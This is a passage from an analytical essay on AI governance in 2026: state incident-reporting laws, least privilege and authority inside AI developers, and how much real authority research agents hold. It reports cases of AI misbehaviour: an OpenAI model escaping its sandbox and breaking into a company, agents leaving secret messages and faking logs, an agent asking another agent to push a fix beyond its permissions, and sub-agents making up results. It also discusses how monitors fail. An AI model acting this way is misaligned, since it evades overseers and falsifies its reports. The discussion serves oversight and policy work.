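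The quarterly summaries could reveal such a drift, but slowly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change minor, it did not have to disclose any of them before the next summary.

New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It also requires large developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. It seems to cover internal use too, since Arnold and Llerena complain that what a state learns from assessments of internal use could end up "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

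### Whether the July 2026 break-in was reportable

Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, claimed without legal argument that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the California, Illinois or New York laws. Arnold and Llerena give a legal argument and reach a less definite answer.

They explain that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The break-in injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply, and an incident must meet all three of its conditions.

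First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this condition was met, because the models might simply have tried whatever worked, and nobody had published evidence on whether they hid what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The condition now looks considerably easier to meet.

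Second, the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. It apparently wasn't designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably meets this condition too.

Third, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to satisfy, since the financial harm was limited and the incident fell far short of the mass injury or damage the laws are meant to address. One could reply that a model breaking into a company on its own initiative and falsifying the record is just what an early warning would look like. But the laws don't define how much risk is "material", and a developer deciding whether to report would have an interest in a higher threshold.

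At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before the evidence about the falsified logs came out. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is surely true, but it doesn't identify which condition this incident failed to meet.

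Bailey is therefore probably right about California, though he is more certain than the law's wording justifies. He is right about New York because its law was not yet in force. For Illinois, the case rests on the shared definition, and a California official's opinion doesn't settle how Illinois would apply it. The European code's reference to serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the incident more easily, since it doesn't depend on whether a model deceived anyone.

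The question is difficult partly because SB 53's drafters were thinking mainly about released products. The bill's findings, as they appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. But the law also requires incident reports to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so the drafters evidently knew that incidents could happen during internal use.

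OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, although one expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also protect the company's lead by burdening its competitors. The state has not yet acted on the gap, and its legislative session ended on 31 August. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further safety legislation (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). As of December 2026, these do not appear to have become law, and the definition of a reportable incident appears unchanged since July.

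Arnold and Llerena would replace that definition with a wider one, covering incidents that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or that show safety measures failing. They object that a developer currently has to know whether a model was deceptive before it must report an incident, even though reports are meant to help people find that out. They also want transparency laws to rely less on deployment and to give governments information about models that the public can't use. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this with little change to their view, since they generally prefer regulating use over development but already make an exception for transparency.

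## Code access and credentials as granted power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI agent that may edit a program has power in this sense, because the program is part of its environment and behaves differently after the edit. An agent that holds a credential also has power, because it can modify its environment through the account behind the credential. In both cases somebody arranged the access, perhaps the engineer who started the agent or the administrator who set up its account. Access to code and credentials therefore seems to be the clearest kind of granted power, which people can give or withhold as they choose. The amount of power is harder to determine, because one permission can affect programs that neither the person nor the agent has opened.

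### What developers give their internal systems

The coding agent in the invented case at the start had the four kinds of access that Kwon and Casper list for internal systems: reading private code, writing to experimental code, launching training runs, and working with other AI systems. Staff may also be able to reconfigure an internal system, such as by changing its standing instructions or connecting it to another tool. But Kwon and Casper describe what such systems can receive, and don't claim that any particular company gives its systems all of it. Evidence about actual practice comes mostly from the companies themselves, much of it from Anthropic.

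Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company was using Claude Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and product safeguards, some of it with frequent human contact and some without. Staff used the model "extensively as an autonomous agent", but it had no permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can reach what. By August Anthropic was also making heavy use of two later models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

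Writing code is the best documented kind of access. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase. He adds that an internal version of a tool called Claude Tag merges more than half of all code into the shared codebase. Several AI reviewers check each change, people look at a sample of the automatic approvals, and some codebases always require a person's approval. Clinton also writes that engineers own "final approval", but that Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. It isn't entirely clear how these two statements fit together.

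There is less information about training runs. Anthropic's April update mentions applications that use computational resources, which may or may not include starting a run. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that OpenAI has stated that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. To do this, an agent needs to see the run's logs and probably its code, but it doesn't need permission to start a run. As for working with other AI systems, Clinton says that agents at Anthropic now routinely message one another on Slack, a workplace chat program.

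Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It says such access is now routine and has made its developers more productive.

None of this is a list of permissions. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of its April update, either because it might help people misuse AI or because it was commercially sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that there is no standard procedure for reporting on internal models, and that neither California's SB 53 nor the European code of practice specifies what a company should disclose about them. It proposes that developers report the share of changes to their training software that a human expert reviews. Clinton's 80% figure doesn't provide this, because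 it covers all kinds of code and measures who wrote the code rather than who reviewed it. The paper acknowledges that developers have some good reasons for keeping quiet. A detailed description of a company's safeguards could help an intruder or a misaligned model evade them.

Outsiders have checked very little of this. When *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* appeared, only two assessments of the kind it proposes had taken place. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a single incident. Neither was a general survey of what a company's agents can access.

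### Whether somebody knowingly granted the access

Someone at Anthropic seems to have knowingly authorised wider internal use of Mythos Preview, so the power this gave the model counts as granted. The company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use it more widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. People could therefore have refused, but they had limited evidence because the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use.

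Other cases fit less well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An employee who did this would know she had started an agent, but not how weak its safeguards were. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also has a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. It would help to know who, if anyone, decided to give those agents that access.

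A person can also deliberately give an agent one permission without knowing most of the consequences. This second kind of ignorance is probably more common, and computer scientists have studied it for decades.

### Permission and authority

Mark Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure programming languages, distinguishes permission from authority, most fully in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*. A permission is a single right of access, while authority is everything its holder can cause, directly or through other programs.

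On a Unix computer, for example, an ordinary user has no permission to write to the file that stores everyone's passwords in scrambled form. She can still change her own password, because she has permission to run a small program that can write to the file and changes only her entry. Her authority therefore includes changing one line of a file that she has no permission to write to. Someone who looked only at her permissions would conclude that she can't change the file at all, and someone who looked only at the program's permissions would conclude that she can change all of it. To work out what she can change, one has to know what the program does.

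Authority in Miller's sense means effective power, not the right to make decisions. But security engineers usually estimate it for a skilled adversary, who may be able to do more than a particular AI model.

Clinton describes a real case in which an agent's permissions gave a misleading picture of its authority. The agent investigates when something breaks at Anthropic. Its three permissions let it write new documents, post in company chat channels, and read the logs of live systems. It may also draft a code change to fix the problem, but it can't put the change into use. After an upgrade to its model, the agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it on Slack to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A person caught the request at a review step, as the company had intended.

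The first agent doesn't seem to have exceeded any of its three permissions, since it was allowed to post messages. But in a company where other agents read messages and act on them, permission to post includes some power to get code changed. Clinton concludes that a company has to count an agent's access to other agents when it works out what the agent can reach, and that the boundary should depend on access and actions, not on "what we believe a model can do". The upgrade illustrates his second point because, judging from his account, the agent's permissions stayed the same and the new model found a use for one of them.

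Anthropic's engineers reached a similar conclusion about network access. They now think of each address on a list of approved internet addresses as a grant of every function that an agent can use there, whereas they used to think of the list as a filter on where the agent could send data. Kwon and Casper argue more generally that if a system can call other AI systems, change code that those systems depend on, and start training runs that affect how later systems behave, no check at a single point will capture the combined risk. For instance, an inspector who reviews only the system's outputs will miss whatever happens when another system acts on them.

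### Why it is hard to compute in advance

No program can, in general, take all the permissions in a system and calculate what each agent could eventually do. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that even a much narrower question cannot be answered in general.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented a computer's security settings as a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for something it might access, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that thing. The table can change according to fixed rules. For example, a rule might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or let a user create a new file and become its owner. The researchers asked whether some sequence of allowed changes to the current table could put a particular right into a cell where it doesn't belong.

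They proved that no program can answer this correctly for every possible table and set of rules. Their proof shows how to make a table imitate any computer program, with the cells as its memory and the rules as its steps, so that the right leaks exactly when the imitated program stops. Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, so no general method can determine whether the right will leak.

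Some real systems can still be analyzed. If nobody can create new users or files, the table can take only a finite number of forms, and one could in principle check them all. But with 100 accounts, 1,000 files and three kinds of right, the table has 300,000 yes-or-no entries and therefore 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, which is far too many to check in practice. Well-chosen rules can make the problem easy. Also in 1976, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder described a simple set of rules for passing on rights under which a program can answer the question quickly, in time proportional to the size of the system.

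Anthropic's decision not to let Mythos Preview manage access controls makes sense because an agent that can't change the table can't add rights to its own row. But the table records only permissions, so it would look the same if the Unix password program had a fault that let users change one another's passwords. To find out what authority an agent has through other programs, somebody has to understand those programs or assume that each one would use all its permissions on the agent's behalf. That assumption gives a safe upper limit, but in a company where most programs share code and data, the limit for one agent may be close to everything the company's computers can do.

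Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is consistent with this. The company listed six ways a misaligned model might do serious damage from inside, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Although the model couldn't manage access controls, Anthropic found that it had the opportunity to carry out most of the actions involved, and that its limited access did not by itself rule out any of the six.

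### One library and forty jobs

An example shows how large the gap can be and how a company can reduce it. A shared library is code that many programs load instead of each having its own copy. Suppose an AI company has a shared library for reading configuration files, and forty scheduled jobs load it every night. Thirty-four run under ordinary accounts, each of which can write only to its own results folder. The other six run under privileged accounts. Of these six jobs, two start training runs, two create and remove staff accounts, one copies finished models into storage, and one deletes old models to free up space.

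The company lets an agent edit the library to fix bugs and gives it no other permission. But each of the forty jobs runs whatever code is in the library under the job's own account, so the agent's edits take effect in all of them. A change to the library could therefore cause the deletion job to delete the wrong models, even though the agent has no credential to delete models and would not appear on a list of everyone who can.

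Now suppose an engineer has the six privileged jobs load a separate copy of the library, and that copy changes only after a person has reviewed the new version. The agent keeps the same single permission, but its unreviewed edits now reach only the thirty-four unprivileged jobs. This is only 15% fewer jobs, but the other six carried nearly all the danger, so the number of jobs an agent can reach is a poor measure of its power.

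The figure of thirty-four is also correct only if nothing passes from the ordinary jobs to the privileged ones. For example, an ordinary job might write a list of models that nobody has used for a year, and the deletion job might delete every model on that list. The agent could then still affect which models are deleted, even though the deletion job no longer loads the agent's unreviewed code. The company would have to find this connection and check the list too. An engineer who knows the six jobs well might find this one in an afternoon, but the company has no general method for finding all such connections.

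The agent's work still reaches the privileged jobs whenever a reviewer approves a new version. If the reviewer understood which jobs load the reviewed copy and what those jobs can do, the work's effect on them is fully granted power. A reviewer who checks only that the code reads configuration files correctly has made a narrower decision.

The drawbacks of this arrangement are that somebody has to do the reviews and the most important jobs get each fix last. If a bug in the library stops every job at three in the morning, the agent can repair the thirty-four ordinary jobs immediately, but the two that start training runs have to wait until a reviewer wakes up.

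### Least privilege inside a developer

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite the forty jobs as support for their view. The engineer made the agent much less powerful without retraining it, studying its motives or asking how intelligent it was. She only needed to know which six jobs mattered most and protect them, not trace every consequence of every edit. Three of the controls in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute apply directly. Least privilege would mean letting the agent edit the library only if its task requires it. Access controls protect the six jobs. Version control stores every earlier state of a program, so if the agent breaks something, the company can restore yesterday's library in minutes.

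The impossibility result of 1976 needn't be a problem, because it concerns arbitrary systems and a company can choose its own rules. If the rules are too complicated to work out who could gain which rights, the company can adopt simpler ones or put the agent on a machine not connected to anything important. A developer is in a better position to do this than most organisations, since it owns the machines, employs the engineers and can switch the agent off.

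Practice at Anthropic partly supports this reply. Clinton recommends giving every agent its own single-purpose identity, with only the permissions its job requires. The engineer who let an agent use her credential could instead have given it an account that could only read the logs. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, takes a similar approach. It keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and gives the machine a temporary token with narrower rights. The token can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and expects a blend of the two.

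Other practices look like what Narayanan and Kapoor would advise. Anthropic's developers write code on remote machines that can connect only to approved addresses. New AI reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which a person must approve their comments until the reviewers have earned trust. His team also tests them by trying to slip malicious changes past them. This closely matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that systems will have to prove reliable in less critical work first. An AI developer can also revoke a system's access, as OpenAI did with its model for very long tasks.

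Tight limits can also make an agent more useful. Anthropic's engineers note that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to live systems. An agent in a well-sealed environment can also work for hours without asking for approval. Approval requests hadn't worked well anyway. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this. When Anthropic restricted the agent's access to files and the network instead, requests fell by 84%. These figures come from a public product, so they may not hold for Anthropic's own staff, but there is no obvious reason why experts would tire of approving requests less than other people do.

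### The usefulness of broad access

Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task needs, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the task bigger. An agent that corrects phone numbers needs very little access, while one that keeps a training cluster running needs to read most of the logs, change the scheduling software, restart machines and perhaps stop other people's runs. A company could apply the principle perfectly and still give the second agent enough access to halt the company's research for a week.

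It can also be hard to know what access a task needs before somebody has done it. When a training run fails, the cause could be in the network, the storage system or a library that nobody has touched for two years. An engineer can give the agent narrow access and be interrupted each time it needs more, or she can give it broad access and get on with something else. If she is busy and the agent has behaved well all month, she will very likely give it broad access.

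Narayanan and Kapoor write that having AI systems complete larger tasks end to end will be "an ever-present temptation" and will make the systems harder to understand and control. But they expect the resulting risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control".

Anthropic's May 2026 post is some of the best evidence of how this check works inside a developer. Anthropic divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. The company widened access anyway, because it would now lose more by not using such agents. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of productivity,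 but a company that believed even half of that figure would find it hard to withdraw that access.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 1 in 100 chance each month of causing a one-hour outage. A better model reduces the chance to 1 in 1,000, and the company responds by giving the agent enough access to cause a ten-hour outage. The expected loss is still 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, per month, but the worst case, which Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy is supposed to limit, is now ten times as bad. A company that looked only at the average would see a more useful agent with no added risk.

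Earlier models did well with less access, so later ones got more, and the company could argue that this is how trust should grow. But if an agent could take down an important service and rarely does, safety depends largely on how the model tends to behave. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to avoid depending on this. Anthropic's engineers seem to share some of their unease, since they advise companies to limit the environment first and only then try to steer the model. They describe the engineering problem as how to cap the damage.

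The natural check also works better for failures that are easy to see. If an agent takes down a service, people notice within minutes and will probably reduce its access that afternoon. Most of the failures Anthropic worries about in its April update are less visible. A model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, or leave a hidden weakness in a program for a later model to exploit. If it succeeded, it would look as productive as before, and the company would have the usual business reasons to give it more access.

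Reversibility has a similar limitation. If a faulty version of the library used by the forty jobs had altered the data in a training run, restoring the old version wouldn't change what the model had already learned. The company would have to discover the problem and then repeat the run, which could take weeks and cost a lot of money.

Whether people keep dangerous power from capable systems therefore depends partly on what companies do as their models improve. In its April update, Anthropic expects that if models were about as capable as its own human research scientists, companies would probably use them routinely for significant technical work "with very little human oversight". Anthropic is thus predicting that greater capability will lead developers, including itself and its competitors, to grant models more power. Nothing forces a developer to do this, and a law or a cautious board could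 prevent it.

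## Research authority when AI does the research

A company can list the code an agent may edit and the credentials it holds, even if it can't trace all the consequences of that access. But it has no similar list of the research decisions the agent influences. The engineer with the failing training cluster had the authority to choose a setting on Wednesday, but by then her agent had stopped twenty of its thirty experiments and written the page she chose from.

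Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would be harder to control if it became superhuman at persuasion, which only works through other people. So when an agent recommends a setting and a person approves it, they can't easily argue that the agent modifies nothing and that the power, in their sense, belongs only to the person. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests, but this doesn't help much here, since an engineer who asked for a recommendation and would like to use it isn't acting against hers.

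Whether the engineer or the agent chose the setting depends on what she would have done if the same page had shown a different setting at the top. The agent chose if she would have picked that one just as readily, and she chose if she would have noticed something odd and gone back to the logs. The same test works for an agent that writes training code or judges whether a result is good enough to build on. In each case, the agent's power extends to whatever its supervisor would have approved.

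### Formal and real authority

Economists have a model of this situation. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who works for her. They call the subordinate the "agent", but that term could be confused with AI agents here.

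The two of them have to choose one of several projects or do nothing. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. The principal studies the projects and learns what each is worth with probability E. The subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the principal has learned enough, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate thinks. If she hasn't but he has, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because his interests overlap with hers enough to make it better than nothing. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. The subordinate's proposal therefore prevails with probability

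(1 − E)e

Here are two cases, one with a principal who studies the projects closely and one with a principal who is too busy to:

| | Careful principal | Busy principal |
|---|---|---|
| E (principal learns enough to choose) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| e (subordinate learns enough to choose) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The principal's own choice prevails | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| The subordinate's proposal prevails | 0.05 | 0.72 |
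| Nothing happens | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The principal has the same right to decide in both columns, and an organisation chart would look the same. But the subordinate chooses 78% of the projects that go ahead when the principal is busy and about 5% when the principal is careful.

Who chooses may not matter much if the principal and subordinate want similar things. Let B be the principal's gain from her own favourite project and αB her gain from the subordinate's favourite, where α is between 0 and 1. Her expected gain, ignoring the effort of studying, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.9, the careful principal expects 0.945B and the busy one only slightly less, 0.848B. If α is 0.3, they expect 0.915B and 0.416B, so the busy principal expects less than half as much as the careful one.

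However, a busy principal can have more subordinates. Suppose she spends less time on each project and can therefore oversee ten subordinates instead of one. Even with α at 0.3, she expects 4.16B in total, over four times as much as the careful principal. Aghion and Tirole list this kind of overload, along with urgent decisions, among the things that increase a subordinate's real authority. An AI company could therefore have a good commercial reason to check each of its agents' choices less, even if those choices are mediocre.

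### Where an AI system may not fit the model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a subordinate each choose how much effort to put into studying the projects. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to study them, so close supervision reduces his initiative. This is one of the main reasons they give why a principal might want to give up control. It probably doesn't apply to an AI agent, which will run its experiments whether or not it has been overruled before. This difference favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because a developer can overrule its agents as often as it likes without discouraging them, and the only remaining drawback is the time the reviewer spends.

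Other differences are less reassuring. The principal in the model studies the projects herself, but the engineer learned about hers from a page the agent wrote. She could think she understood the choice well without knowing that the best setting was among the twenty experiments the agent had stopped. Her true E would then be much lower than she thinks.

The model also assumes that the subordinate's proposal is better for the principal than nothing, so it makes sense for her to accept proposals she hasn't checked. A misaligned system might break this assumption. For example, if 99 proposals in 100 bring a gain of 1 and the other brings a loss of 200, the average is a loss of about 1 per proposal, and the engineer should reject everything she can't check herself. But she would have to know these odds, and 99 good proposals in a row would lead her to think she should accept unchecked proposals.

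Finally, the principal and subordinate make one decision, whereas a research project involves many, and later ones build on earlier ones. Even the careful principal loses control of some. If the subordinate has a 0.05 chance of making each of ten decisions, and the chances are independent, there is a 40% chance that he makes at least one. If he chooses which data to use, the principal may spend the next month making careful choices about the wrong data.

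### Rubber stamps, audits and monitors

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this problem. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that requiring a person to approve every action of an AI system removes most of the benefit of automation. The arrangement then either "devolves into the human acting as a rubber stamp" or loses to a less safe competitor. In the model's terms, a rubber stamp is a principal with full formal authority and an E near zero. So they accept that the right to approve doesn't show who is in control. They also emphasize that approving every action is only one, extreme form of human oversight.

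"AI as Normal Technology" favors audits, and monitoring that brings in a person only "when truly needed". It also predicts that people will spend more of their time specifying what they want, which is a large part of the work when a company outsources software.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. An automatic monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent can carry it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

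This monitoring looks like what Narayanan and Kapoor recommended, and people couldn't do it by hand. It should work best on actions that look wrong, such as an agent opening files it has no reason to open. But a poor research decision usually looks normal. When the engineer's agent stopped twenty experiments, every stop was within its permissions and resembled decisions researchers make daily. A monitor would probably have allowed all twenty. The only way to find out that one of the experiments would have given the best result is to finish it.

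The company could, for instance, audit the agent's judgement by picking two of the twenty stopped experiments at random, running them to the end, and comparing them with the agent's winner. If it did this every week for a few months, it would learn how good the agent's judgement was, though usually too late to change the decisions it had checked. It would also have to use chips on experiments that the agent had stopped, perhaps correctly, as wasteful.

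Human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process leaves the next slowest part as the constraint.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three futures that Anthropic has sketched. Anthropic believes it is on the path to the second, in which efficiency keeps rising, humans keep "directional control", and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. If 100 people oversee the work of 10,000, each directs the output of 100. In a 40-hour week with no other duties, each overseer could spend 24 minutes on what was once a person's full week of work, or 2.4 minutes if the company did the work of 100,000. That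 might well be enough time to choose the direction, but not to check many of the choices made along the way.

### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic published the figure of 30,000 agents in September 2026, together with the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

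Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Those models might rate AI's contribution too high or too low, and outsiders can't easily check the ratings. Written records also miss some relevant decisions. Nobody would have discussed the twenty stopped experiments on Slack, because only the agent had considered them.

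A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months seems less gradual than the increase in automation that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But a scale with discrete levels can make a change look more sudden than it was. If Claude had been just below the threshold for AL4 on a quarter of the work, a modest improvement could have moved all of that work from AL3 to AL4.

More importantly, "leads" describes who does the work and gives fairly little information about who controls it. A supervisor of AL4 work could study every result or approve them all unread. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the index is better evidence about the AI's e than about the supervisor's E, and the AI's real authority depends on both.

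It also matters which decisions the AI makes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how its employees' work changes with experience. New employees carry out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they receive a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic wrote that Claude still had large gaps in its judgement when choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

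OpenAI has made a similar division. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

Setting priorities is a form of control, since a person who decides that the company will work on training failures rules out many other projects. But the engineer set the priority too, and the agent still decided which experiments to finish. Longer tasks involve more such decisions.

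METR published later figures in November. It had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and reviewing internal data that included scores for unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's own index of test results. Its overall range was wider, at 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but was very uncertain about that share. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement.

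METR also found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, but it saw signs that these might soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish largely agreed. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

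An assistant can have considerable real authority if the person it assists has little time, so this doesn't settle how much authority the models have. It does count against the idea that Anthropic's researchers now only watch the research.

### Giving agents a whole research question

A more direct way to find out whether AI systems have good research judgement is to let them use it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this with two research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote the normal-technology essay, both took part, Kapoor as a joint first author and Narayanan as the last author.

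The test was designed to avoid two weaknesses of earlier ones. In most benchmarks, an agent tries to improve a known score, so it doesn't have to choose what to study. Other researchers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

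Kirgis and colleagues found two teams that had submitted unpublished papers to NeurIPS, gave each paper's central question to an AI agent, and had the teams grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, more money for experiments, a computer and access to the open web. It could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that could see only the finished paper.

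The agents did the engineering, apart from one software fault that people fixed. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

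But the original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problem was that the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then argued, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

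The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. The agents also spent less than half of the money available for the model.

Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out this kind of subordinate. Their subordinate either learns what the projects are worth or knows that he hasn't. The second agent hadn't learned much about whether a detector was possible, but it wrote a paper arguing that one wasn't. If nobody checks, an agent with bad judgement can have as much real authority as one with good judgement. Suppose a developer's agent wrote a similar paper and a busy manager believed it. The company would drop a line of research because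 of a few weak experiments.

The agents showed little sign of dishonesty and gave up more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases a secondary agent misreported or made up results, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught all five. One agent also saved an access token in its code repository, a kind of mistake that matters more inside a company than in an experiment.

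The study has clear limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. It covers only two questions. The reviewers were also co-authors, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, though this time the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's AI research abilities. They disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which may have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results.

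They also acknowledge that nobody outside a leading developer knows how much of its progress depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score. If progress comes mostly from improving known scores, agents with poor research judgement could still do much of the work. This may be why the study is compatible with Anthropic's 26%.

The results support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that poor performance will discourage people from handing over control. Any research director who read these two papers would hesitate to let the agents run a project alone. But the reviewers were unusually well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same questions, so their E was about as high as anyone's could be. A less expert reader would probably have rejected the papers too, because they were hard to read and exceeded the page limit. If the next model writes clearly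 and keeps to nine pages but chooses its data just as badly, that reader may not notice the bad data.

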